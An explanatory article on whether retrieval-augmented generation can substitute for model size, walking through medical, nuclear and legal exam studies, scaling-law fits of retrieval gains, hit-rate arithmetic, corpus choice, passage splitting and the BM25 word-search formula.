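# Can Retrieved Knowledge Replace Model Size? Small Language Models on Professional Knowledge Tests

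## The question, the retrieval pipeline and what counts as substitution

A large language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program predicts text well. Whatever the model can recall about medicine, law or engineering is stored in these parameters. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. An 8B model has eight billion, and the largest models have several hundred billion or more. Other things being equal, a model with fewer parameters stores fewer facts.

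Retrieval gives a model facts from outside its parameters. Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents (the corpus), picks the passages that look most relevant and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A model that answers from its parameters alone works closed-book.

If retrieval can make up for size, a small model (one with up to about 10B parameters that runs on a single graphics card) could do specialist work that otherwise requires a model ten or a hundred times larger. Professional exams are a good way to test this because they have fixed answers and often a pass mark that human candidates must also meet.

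### One exam item, without documents and with them

MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical board exams, includes a question about a 32-year-old woman who has had ulcerative colitis for a year. She arrives at the emergency department after five weeks of abdominal pain and bloody diarrhea. She has a fever, a pulse of 120, low blood pressure and a rigid, distended abdomen. The candidate must choose the next step from a barium enema, a CT scan with contrast, CT angiography, a plain abdominal x-ray and a colonoscopy. The right answer is the x-ray. Her signs point to toxic megacolon, a dangerous widening of the colon, and a colonoscopy could perforate it.

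In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025, revised 2026) gave this item to five models of roughly 2B to 4B parameters. Closed-book, every model got it wrong on every attempt, answering colonoscopy or CT. The researchers then placed five short reference notes ahead of the question. According to the closest note, a plain x-ray comes first when a doctor suspects toxic megacolon, and colonoscopy risks perforation in such patients. With the notes in its prompt and its parameters unchanged, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B (2026) answered "abdominal x-ray" and gave the perforation risk as its reason for rejecting colonoscopy.

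These notes came from GPT-5, a much larger model from OpenAI, rather than from a guideline that a doctor would consult. GPT-5 wrote them in advance from practice questions on similar cases, using the correct answers and the small models' typical mistakes. The experiments also used ordinary textbook pages, which for this question included a sentence on toxic megacolon among others on endoscopy and biopsy. Over the full MedQA test, textbook passages raised the five models' mean accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 10.6 for the notes. A plainly stated fact can evidently decide a question once it is in the prompt, but retrieving that fact from ordinary documents is harder. Here, the case description never mentions toxic megacolon by name, so the search has only the symptoms and the words "ulcerative colitis" to go on.

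### Why an institution would want a small local model

Many of the strongest commercial models are proprietary. They run only on servers that their developers control, so customers can send them text and get text back but cannot copy or inspect them. Anyone can download the parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model, so an institution can run it on its own machines, offline if need be. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* that developers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data and code. They argue that the main advantage of open-weight models for a hospital is confidentiality, since patient data need not leave its secure systems.

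The nuclear industry is a stricter case. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, report that utilities and national laboratories routinely work under rules that prohibit sending plant-related text to outside servers. Regulators also want to inspect a model's weights, training data and search index in one place. These conditions rule out closed commercial models, however accurate they are. Hwang, Lee and Alam therefore used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B (2026), which is about three times the upper limit for a small model but still fits on one workstation with 128 GB of memory. Law offices have much the same concern about sending client files to outside servers. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, argue for local models in any workplace where staff search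 long documents containing sensitive information.

Large models need expensive hardware even when their weights are open. DeepSeek R1, the open-weight model that scored highest in the cardiology test, has 671B parameters. According to Alkiek and colleagues, a 175B model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up more than 300 GB of graphics memory and needs several data-center cards. By the same arithmetic, an 8B model needs about 16 GB. Tarabanis and colleagues worry that the cost of running large models will push smaller and rural health systems toward commercial products, or leave them without accurate models.

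Retrieval is also useful when the facts change. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) worked with UK Government public health guidance, which officials revise as evidence and outbreaks develop. An agency can replace a document in the corpus on the day the advice changes, without retraining the model.

### The pipeline in one pass

Froma and colleagues built a plain version of a retrieval system for a 406-page flight manual, and its steps are typical.

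The preparation happens once. Software cuts the manual into 2,497 short passages. A separate network, the embedding model, converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index. Some systems index words instead. Hwang and colleagues, for example, rank passages by the words they share with the question and give extra weight to rare words.

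When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way. The software compares the question's vector with all 2,497 stored vectors and keeps the five closest passages. No other passages reach the model, so the cutoff matters. Tarabanis and colleagues allowed up to 15 passages from a corpus of 123 cardiology guidelines and textbooks, while Hwang and colleagues used four passages totaling at most 7,000 characters.

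In the cardiology test, each model rewrote the question as a search query before retrieval. As the authors acknowledge, some of the difference in gains between models may come from how well they wrote queries rather than how well they used the passages.

Next the software assembles the prompt. Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, write this step as a formula, which in slightly simplified form is

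prompt = Template ‖ E(q) ‖ q

where q is the question, E(q) is the retrieved evidence, Template is a standing instruction such as "Answer the following question", and ‖ means joining pieces of text end to end. The model generates its answer from this prompt. On a multiple-choice exam a script then extracts the chosen letter, and Hwang and colleagues count a reply without a recognizable letter as wrong.

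Either the search or the model can be at fault when the answer is wrong. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the search returns a passage that contains the needed evidence. Evidence use is how often the model turns such a passage into a correct answer. If h is the hit rate, u the evidence use, and m the model's accuracy on the questions where the search misses, then

accuracy with retrieval = h × u + (1 − h) × m

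With invented values of 80% for h, 80% for u and 40% for m, the result is 0.64 + 0.08, or 72%. A perfect search would raise it only to 80%, because the model still fails one time in five when given a sufficient passage. To measure u by itself, experimenters skip the search and give the model an oracle passage, chosen because it contains the answer.

m can fall below the model's closed-book accuracy on the same questions, because added text sometimes leads a model to answer incorrectly where it would otherwise have been right, an effect known as distraction. Alkiek and colleagues found that when the textbook passages lacked the deciding fact, a third of the small models' correct closed-book answers became wrong.

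### Three claims and four scores

Authors who report that small models with retrieval match large ones can mean quite different things. Four accuracy scores, all from the same test, keep the meanings apart. S0 is the small model's accuracy closed-book and SR its accuracy with retrieval. L0 and LR are the same two scores for the large model. Three claims follow:

- (a) The small model improves with retrieval: SR is above S0.
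- (b) The small model with retrieval reaches the large model working closed-book: SR is at least L0.
- (c) The small model with retrieval reaches the large model given the same documents: SR is at least LR.

A common summary figure is gap closure, the share of the closed-book gap between the two models that retrieval to the small model removes:

gap closure = (SR − S0) / (L0 − S0)

Suppose a small and a large model sit the same 200-question exam and score as follows. All the numbers are invented.

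| Invented scores | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | S0 = 50% | SR = 72% |
| Large model | L0 = 70% | LR = 84% |

Claim (a) holds, since the small model gains 22 points. Claim (b) also holds, because the small model with retrieval scores 72% and the large model without it scores 70%, which gives a gap closure of 22/20, or 110%. Claim (c) fails because the large model also gained 14 points from the documents, so retrieval only narrowed the difference between the two models from 20 points to 12. For claim (c) to hold, the small model would have had to gain 20 points more than the large one, and it gained 8 more.

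Claim (b) compares a small model that has documents with a large model that does not. This is the right comparison for an office deciding whether to switch from the large model to the small one. It does not show that size no longer matters, because anyone who can give documents to a small model can usually give them to a large one too. Only claim (c) is substitution in the strict sense, where the extra parameters add nothing once the model has the documents. A power plant that cannot use a large model may care only whether SR reaches the pass mark.

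Published tests differ in which of these claims they support. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the invented pattern in one model family. On 104 radiology questions, retrieval raised Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) from 55% to 71%, just past the 70B version's closed-book 70%, but it also raised the 70B version to 78%. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), which uses questions from fusion research, includes a case where only claim (a) holds. Gemma 4 gained about 14 points from retrieval but still scored well below GPT-5.4 working closed-book. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from retrieval, so claims (b) and (c) are nearly the same test in this case. Even claim (a) can fail. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), retrieval often lowered the accuracy of 7B and 8B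 models on biomedical questions.

The distinction also explains some conclusions that seem to conflict. Feldman and colleagues write that retrieval quality can "compensate for reduced parameter count". Their evidence supports claim (b), because Llama 3.1 8B (2024) with retrieval scored 97.9% on their public health questions, while GPT-4.5 (2025) scored 92.5% closed-book. They did not give GPT-4.5 the documents, so LR for that model is missing. Llama 3.3 70B (2024), which did get them, scored 99.5%. Its lead over the 8B model is small, but a language model wrote the questions from passages in the same corpus, which makes them unusually easy to look up. Kelber and colleagues call retrieval and model scale "complementary rather than interchangeable". Their tests bear on claim (c) at a smaller scale. Given the same oracle passages from medical abstracts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 75.6% of questions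 correctly and Llama 3.2 3B (2024) answered 62.4%.

Gap closure goes above 100% when the small model overtakes the large one, and below zero when retrieval lowers the small model's score. A narrow closed-book gap inflates it. Alkiek and colleagues measured small models against GPT-5 closed-book. In medicine, a gain of 10.6 points closed 35% of the gap. On mathematical word problems, where the gap was only 5.9 points, a gain of 2.4 points closed 41%. Because the formula does not include LR, a gap closure of 100% does not settle claim (c).

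### What professional tests ask for

How much retrieval can help on an exam depends largely on how many of the answers can be looked up. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers, labels its questions by the kind of thinking they require. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, collected 30 of its sample exams and counted 114 questions that require recalling a term, 667 that require understanding or interpreting a concept, 245 that require applying one, and 135 that require analysis. Only about one question in ten is pure recall, but retrieval can probably help with a larger share, since a paragraph of the syllabus may well answer a question about a concept.

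Applying knowledge to a case takes more than looking up a fact. In the board-exam question about the woman with colitis, a reference text can supply which imaging to order first. But the candidate also has to recognize toxic megacolon from her fever, pulse and rigid abdomen, and the text is of little use until then.

Even a trivial calculation adds a step after the lookup. One of Froma and colleagues' questions about the flight manual asked how long a plane takes to reverse direction in the air at the standard rate of turn. The assistant often gave the time for a full 360° turn, and participants who saw that time often didn't notice that they needed to halve it. They did worse on this question than on any other. Some exams also include material that text search doesn't handle. In the reactor operator papers, 136 of the 697 scored questions depend on a figure, such as a diagram of a plant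 system, which the model has to interpret whatever the retrieved passages contain.

Alkiek and colleagues tested how often supplying background facts corrects a model's wrong answers. They took the questions that a model missed on all five attempts, which they interpreted as a sign that it lacked a fact, and added only the background facts from their notes. This corrected the answers to about a fifth of those questions in medicine and about a tenth in law. Bar-exam options often differ in a single condition, so a model can still choose the wrong one even with the right rule in its prompt.

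## How a searchable text store trades off against parameters and training data

Small models lack far more facts than large ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the difference with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text leading up to a fact and had it finish the statement or answer a question about it. If the model succeeded at either task in more than half of its attempts, they counted the fact as stored. By this measure, Google's Gemma 3 1B (2025) lacked 85% of the facts and Gemma 3 27B lacked 23%.

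How useful a document store is compared with extra parameters or training text depends on why small models lack the facts it contains.

### Why small models lose rare facts first

Storage space is only part of the explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models trained on controlled sets of facts can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate a 7B model holds 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. At either rate, an 8B model should have room for a professional syllabus.

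A model must see a fact many times to use that capacity fully. The 2-bit figure holds when the model sees each fact about 1,000 times, and it falls to 1 bit with 100 exposures. Ordinary training usually passes over its text once, so a fact is repeated only if many documents state it. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu et al., 2024) found that models memorized almost nothing accurately in fewer than about 35 passes.

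Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, gave very small networks up to 40,000 exposures to each fact and tuned the training settings extensively. Capacity then grew exponentially with the network's width, much faster than a fixed number of bits per parameter would allow. The published capacity estimates are therefore not hard limits, but developers do not repeat a clinical guideline 40,000 times during training.

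Real training text repeats some facts often and others rarely. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The open model BLOOM 176B (2022) answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Because questions about rare facts might simply be harder, they also trained a 4.8B-parameter model twice, once with all the documents and once without those relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy on those questions dropped sharply where many documents had been removed, which suggests that the documents had caused the higher accuracy.

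Size and frequency can make up for each other to some extent. For *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models from 1B to 405B, they fitted the quality of the lists with

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. In this formula, ten times as many parameters raise quality as much as about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. The two quantities explain 60% of the variation, so training methods and other differences between models matter as well.

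Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to interference. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap and disturb one another. A topic that appears often in training leaves a signal strong enough to stand out. Interference is stronger in models with fewer parameters, and the rarest topics are lost first. Citation counts fit this account. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the larger model recalled more obscure papers. Professional exams probably draw on both common and rare knowledge, since a textbook principle may appear on thousands of web pages and a detail of one national guideline on only a few.

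Newer small models do not seem to have escaped this limit. Alkiek and colleagues note that the number of parameters needed to reach a fixed benchmark score has been halving about every 3.5 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether the same holds for obscure facts, using 1,400 questions on topics such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points of accuracy. Among models of equal size released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The halving trend would have predicted 1.29 points a month. Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them and dropped those that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one missed. This probably builds some of the size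 effect into the test, but is less likely to explain the flat trend over time.

Large models can fail to recall facts they have stored. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when asked directly. A passage in the prompt can therefore help a large model too, by supplying the facts it fails to recall.

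### RETRO, Atlas and the idea of replacing parameters with text

Two systems suggest that a searchable text store can substitute for parameters. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) built RETRO, a 7.5B model that looks up similar passages as it generates text. Its store held 1.75 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). RETRO predicted text better than closed-book models of 178B and 280B on most parts of a standard collection. The researchers compared the gain to a tenfold increase in parameters, although some of it came from test text that also appeared in the store. In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave an 11B model 64 practice questions and a searchable index. It answered 42.4% of a set of real Google queries correctly, almost 3 points more than Google's 540B PaLM. When Izacard's team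 replaced a 2017 copy of Wikipedia in the index with one from 2020, the model's answers changed to match without retraining. In both comparisons the large models worked closed-book, so the results support claim (b) but do not bear on claim (c), where both models have the documents. RETRO's other results are discouraging for claim (c), because its gain from retrieval stayed about the same from 150M to 7B parameters, and an equal gain at every size would not narrow the gap between small and large models.

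### Training small models from scratch to measure the trade

Released models differ in their training text as well as their size, which makes it hard to tell what retrieval replaces. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, avoided this problem by training their own models. They used one open design, OLMo-2, at six sizes (30M, 136M, 233M, 728M, 1B and 3B parameters) and drew all the training text from one web collection. The 1B model trained on up to 100B tokens. They also evaluated the models at many points during training to vary how much text each had seen.

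The stores came from a part of the same collection that the models had not trained on. Passages were added in a fixed random order, so each larger store contained all the text in the smaller ones, and comparisons between store sizes were not confounded by different selections of text. The largest stores held 20 tokens per model parameter, up to 20B tokens. For each question, the same search method returned five passages of up to 900 tokens.

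The nine tests cover science, general facts and everyday reasoning. The researchers' main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer, which shows how much probability a model gives to the answer's text. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every character and 2 if it gives each character a probability of one half on average, so lower is better.

They first fitted the perplexity of the models without retrieval:

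P(N, D) = A · (N/10⁹)^(−α) + B · (D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀

Then they subtracted a gain from retrieval:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η · R/10⁹)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store.
- A and α describe how perplexity falls as the model grows, and B and β how it falls as the training text grows. L₀ is the floor that remains however large both become.
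- C sets the size of the retrieval gain for a 1B model with ten training tokens per parameter.
- δ describes how the gain changes with model size. If δ is positive, a model with ten times as many parameters has its gain divided by 10^δ. If δ is zero, all sizes gain equally, as RETRO's results suggested. If δ is negative, larger models gain more.
- ζ does the same for training tokens per parameter (D/N). A positive ζ means that a lightly trained model gains more than a heavily trained one.
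- η describes how early the gain sets in as the store grows. The fit pushed η to the highest value allowed on every test, so the data do not determine it.

To see what δ does, take a 1B and a 3B model with the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same store. The factors containing ζ and η are then equal for both models and cancel, which leaves

gain of the 1B model / gain of the 3B model = 3^δ

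On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, δ is 0.814 and the ratio is about 2.4. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, δ is −0.433 and the ratio is about 0.6, so the 3B model gains more on that test. The table gives the fitted exponents and the ratio for each of the nine tests.

| Test | δ | Gain at 1B ÷ gain at 3B | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.814 | 2.4 | 0.388 |
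| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 0.604 | 1.9 | 0.258 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.731 | 2.2 | 0.164 |
| ARC Challenge (school science, harder) | 0.469 | 1.7 | 0.162 |
| ARC Easy (school science, easier) | 0.340 | 1.5 | 0.101 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.401 | 1.6 | 0.072 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 1.295 | 4.1 | 0.277 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions with hidden steps) | −0.109 | 0.9 | −0.236 |
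| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | −0.433 | 0.6 | −0.247 |

Smaller and less trained models gained more on seven of the nine tests. The exponents describe ratios of gains, though, and a large ratio can go with tiny gains. HellaSwag has the highest δ, but its C is almost eighty times smaller than SimpleQA's, so a 1B-parameter model hardly gains anything.

Letting the gain depend on model size also improves the formula's accuracy only modestly. When Singh and colleagues predicted results they had left out of the fit, the full formula was off by 6.3% on average, compared with 7.0% for a version with the same gain for every model and 9.2% for a version with no retrieval term. Still, the full formula was more accurate than the same-gain version on all nine tests.

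### Store size and repeated text

Most of the gain came from fairly small stores. With one stored token per parameter, the models reached a median of 91% of the largest gain observed. For the 1B model, a store of 1B tokens was almost as good as one of 20B.

RETRO, by contrast, kept improving as its store grew to 1.75 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. Both findings can be right, because RETRO's range extended much further and some of its improvement came from overlap with the test. The 91% figure also applies to random web pages, most of which are useless for any given question, so it does not imply that an 8B model needs 8B tokens of cardiology text. A hospital's collection of guidelines is far smaller than that, but people chose its contents to answer the questions doctors ask.

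To test how much of the gain depends on the stored text being new to the model, the researchers built further stores for the 728M, 1B and 3B models from text those models had already trained on. These stores preserved 72% to 92% of the gain from unseen text. The extra benefit of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and shrank toward zero as training continued. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) had also found retrieval from a model's own training text useful in an earlier paper, *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*.

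This fits what is known about how models store information. A model usually can't memorize a document's details in one pass, and it may be unable to recall even what it has stored, so a small model can benefit from retrieving a public guideline that was already in its training data. The result is weaker evidence about documents unlike anything in the training data, such as a power plant's internal procedures. Singh and colleagues' unseen text came from the same web collection as the training text and probably repeated many of the same facts, so truly new documents may well help more than the experiment suggests.

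### When stored text can replace training text

To compare stored text with training text, Singh and colleagues calculated how much more training would have produced the same improvement:

σ = (D_eff − D) / R

(This σ is unrelated to the S-shaped function above.) D is the amount of text the model trained on, and D_eff is the amount it would have needed, according to the first formula, to reach the same perplexity without retrieval. Suppose a model trained on 10B tokens, and a store of 1B tokens brings it to the perplexity that the formula predicts for 14B training tokens. Then σ is 4, meaning each stored token has replaced four training tokens.

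Stored text was a poor replacement early in training. On ARC Challenge, σ was 0.06 at one training token per parameter, 9.1 at ten and 11.2 at a hundred. Across all the tests, the researchers estimated the crossover at about five training tokens per parameter, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 6.4. Below that point, a developer gets more from additional training. An 8B model passes it after 40B tokens, less than half of what the study's 1B model trained on, so the crossover matters mainly when designing a new model and hardly at all when choosing a finished one.

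σ can be high even when retrieval helps only slightly, because late in training each further improvement takes much more text, so a slight gain is equivalent to many training tokens. CommonsenseQA is the extreme case, with a β of only 0.087. Halving the part of its perplexity that depends on training text would take nearly 3,000 times as much text, and its σ values run from the hundreds into the thousands. Retrieval removed the most perplexity per billion stored tokens in the 30M models, and this benefit had mostly levelled off by 3B.

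Counting tokens also leaves out the computation needed to search them. Converting the passages into vectors with an 8B network took almost twelve times as much computation as training the 30M model, though only about a quarter as much as training the 3B model. For each question, the model must then process five passages, which can fill its entire 4,096-token prompt.

### More probability for small models, more correct answers for large ones

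Perplexity does not measure how many questions a model answers correctly, so Singh and colleagues refitted their formula for the six multiple-choice tests using error rate instead. Both δ and ζ were negative on all six, meaning that larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval. The perplexity fits had shown the opposite on five of the six tests.

The two results measure different things. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the right answer. A multiple-choice score depends on whether that probability is higher than the probability of every other option. The following invented example has one question and two models:

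| Invented probabilities | Right answer | Best wrong option | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, closed-book | 1% | 4% | wrong option |
| Small model with retrieval | 5% | 9% | wrong option |
| Large model, closed-book | 10% | 12% | wrong option |
| Large model with retrieval | 13% | 9% | right answer |

Retrieval makes the right answer five times as likely for the small model and only 1.3 times as likely for the large one. But the passages also make the wrong option more likely for the small model, and its choice stays the same. Both options can become more likely because the model also gives some probability to other text. The large model gains less probability but answers one more question correctly.

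In the experiment, a passage on the right topic may have made all the related options more plausible, leaving the model to work out which of them the passage supported. An intermediate measure, which compares the right option's probability with the others', had exponents with the same sign as those for error rate on five of the six tests. The reversal therefore appears as soon as the competing options enter the calculation.

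The accuracy result counts against claim (c), because it means giving both models the same documents would widen the gap between them. It also weakens the best evidence for small models in the perplexity fits. On SimpleQA, where the 1B model's gain was 2.4 times the 3B model's, the share of exactly correct answers barely changed between conditions, and the researchers could not fit the formula to that share.

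Tests of larger models on medical questions show a different pattern, with smaller gains as size increases. Alkiek and colleagues' notes raised the MedQA accuracy of Qwen 3.5 by 15.9 points at 2B and 5.3 at 4B, and that of Gemma 4 by 12.2 points in the smaller version and 9.1 in the larger. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, the 7B model also gained more than the 70B one. The benefit may first rise with size and then fall, because a model with a few hundred million parameters may be too weak to pick out the answer from a passage, while a 70B model can already answer many of the questions without help. Singh and colleagues' models would then lie mostly on the rising side. The comparison is loose, however, because Alkiek and colleagues' notes were much easier to use than random web pages, and their models had further training in following instructions.

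### How far the results extend

Singh and colleagues' largest model has 3B parameters, and they trained it on only 25 tokens per parameter, compared with 100 to 150 for their smaller models. None of their tests is a professional exam. School science questions may resemble the factual part of a licensing test, but none of the test questions require applying a rule to a long case description.

Using the same search method throughout isolates the effect of store size but probably understates what a better search could achieve. In one check, the researchers added the correct answer to the search query, which no real user could do. This produced modest gains on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA and almost none on mathematical word problems, where the question usually contains all the information needed. Retrieval worked best when a passage supplied one concrete fact. For example, a model asked when anyone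 was last on the moon answered "200 years ago" without documents, but 1972 after the search returned a timeline of the Apollo missions.

Singh and colleagues tested how well the formula extends to other sizes by leaving out one model size at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The average error was 33% for the 30M model and 5% for the 3B model, so extrapolating to slightly larger models looks safer than extrapolating to smaller ones. An 8B model is almost three times larger than the largest model in the data, and a 70B model is more than twenty times larger.

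## Finding the right evidence: corpus, search and number of passages

Singh and colleagues kept the search method the same and varied the models and the store. An institution that runs a small model on its own documents must also choose a search method. Its choices of documents, search method and number of passages in the prompt all affect how often the model receives the evidence it needs.

### How often the search has to succeed

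Because added text can distract a model, the hit rate has to reach a certain level before retrieval is worthwhile. As before, h is the hit rate, u is the model's accuracy when it has the right passage, and m is its accuracy when the search misses. If a is the model's closed-book accuracy, retrieval helps when

h × u + (1 − h) × m > a

Rearranging this for h gives

h > (a − m) / (u − m)

The right-hand side is the break-even hit rate. Suppose, with invented values, that a small model scores 55% closed-book, 80% with the right passage and 45% with a wrong one. The break-even hit rate is 10/35, or about 29%. At a hit rate of 46%, the model scores 0.46 × 80 + 0.54 × 45 = 61.1%, a gain of about 6 points, compared with 25 points if the search always found the right passage.

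A stronger model gains less from the same search. If a large model scores 75% closed-book, 82% with the right passage and 70% with a wrong one, the break-even hit rate rises to 5/12, or about 42%, and the 46% hit rate adds only half a point. If a model does no better with the right passage than closed-book, no hit rate is enough. This may be true of some small models, since *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that models of up to 7B parameters failed to extract the answer from a passage that contained it at least 85% of the time.

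Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation*, tested retrieval on 436 questions about combustion science. Accuracy was 23.35% closed-book and 21.1% with passages on other combustion topics. The search returned the exact source text for 43.7% of questions, and accuracy on those was about 70%. Retrieval raised the overall score to 58.24%. By these figures, retrieval breaks even when the search finds the source text for about 5% of questions, or (23.35 − 21.1) / (70 − 21.1). The threshold is low because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-5 had failed closed-book, which left few correct answers to lose. On a licensing exam, where a small model may already answer half the questions correctly, the search has to find the source text more often to break even.

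In the combustion test, accuracy was still about 50% when the search missed the passage a question was written from, far above the 21.1% with unrelated passages. The store contained only the 2,982 text segments that the researchers had selected for writing questions, and other segments on the same subject probably supplied much of the answer. A hit rate based on one designated passage can therefore understate how well the search worked.

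### What the corpus covers

No search method can find a passage that the corpus lacks. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, tested an extreme case, a corpus from the wrong field. They turned recordings of 40 Korean conference sessions on medicine and finance into question-and-answer pairs. They then gave six open-weight models of 2.4B to 9B parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B (2024) and Qwen 3.5 9B (2026), the three pairs closest to each test question. A correct answer scored 1 and a partly correct one 0.5. The models averaged 0.231 closed-book and 0.748 with the corpus from the right field. When the researchers swapped the corpora, giving the models finance pairs for medical questions and vice versa, the average fell to 0.100, less than half the closed-book score.

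The 0.748 was obtained with close to best-case coverage, because the test questions came from the same sessions as the corpus. For 95% to 98% of questions, the search returned at least one pair from the right session. Much of the material was also new to far larger models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 (both 2026) both missed the core of the answer closed-book for more than a third of the pairs.

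Editing the corpus made much less difference. Shin and Kim prepared four versions with different amounts of automatic rewriting and filtering. Six human experts gave the most heavily processed version the highest ratings, but the small models scored 0.748 with it and 0.767 with the unprocessed one.

A very large corpus doesn't guarantee that the search will find what a question needs. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, searched 23.9 million PubMed articles together with textbooks, clinical guidelines, a medical reference work and Wikipedia. Each of 200 questions had a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, and medical experts checked which of the top 16 passages supported those facts. Only 21.8% of the passages supported any of them, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did.

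Finding evidence was harder for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam than for questions from patients. The 16 passages together covered 28% of the essential facts for the exam-style questions and 54% for the patients' questions. The break-even formula doesn't account for partial coverage, because it treats every search as a complete hit or a complete miss. The search found at least one relevant passage for 63% of the exam-style questions, but a clinical question may depend on four facts, and the passages may contain only one of them. On the full set of 308 exam-style questions, retrieval lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 49.4% to 45.8%.

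The mix of sources also mattered. In Kim and colleagues' tests, only the complete corpus improved the results of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on every type of question. Using only Wikipedia or only medical reference works lowered accuracy on published clinical cases.

Irrelevant documents in the store seem to do little harm if they are far from the subject. Sun, Genovese and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Modeling of Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested Phi-3-mini and BioMistral 7B (both 2024) on 40 questions about plastic surgery. They enlarged the store about 500-fold, from part of one surgical handbook to twelve textbooks and a third of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and checked that the additions did not contain the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the models' answers to the reference answers was 0.030 higher with the largest store than with the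 smallest. However, an answer can resemble the reference in wording and meaning and still be wrong.

### Cutting documents into passages

The simplest way to divide a document is by fixed length, for example every 256 tokens, but the cuts then often fall in the middle of a sentence or an argument. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, split medical textbooks this way and found that retrieval worked about as well as no retrieval. They switched to passages that stayed within one section and ended at a full stop.

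Semantic splitting divides a text by meaning. The software converts each sentence into a vector, measures how much it differs from the next, and starts a new passage where the difference is unusually large. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* (Phuong, Ruan and Chen, 2026) compared this with fixed-length splitting on *Miller's Anesthesia*, a standard textbook. Semantic splitting led to relevant text on all ten questions tested and fixed-length splitting on eight, but ten questions are too few to show a real difference. In one example, fixed-length splitting returned clipped phrases mixed with page headers, while semantic splitting returned a complete paragraph on the right topic, although the evidence for that question was on the following page.

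The exact passage length seems less important. Sun and colleagues found no overall difference between 128 and 256 tokens, although the longer passages gave slightly better answers with Phi-3-mini and on questions that combine several facts. Such questions probably benefit when related statements stay together.

### Searching by words

The standard formula for word search is BM25, which gives each passage d a score for a question q:

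score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L))

The sum runs over the words t in the question. The parts of the formula have the following meanings:

- f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage.
- |d| is the length of the passage and L is the average passage length. The constant b, often 0.75, controls how much the formula penalizes long passages, which contain more words by chance.
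- k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits the value of repetition.
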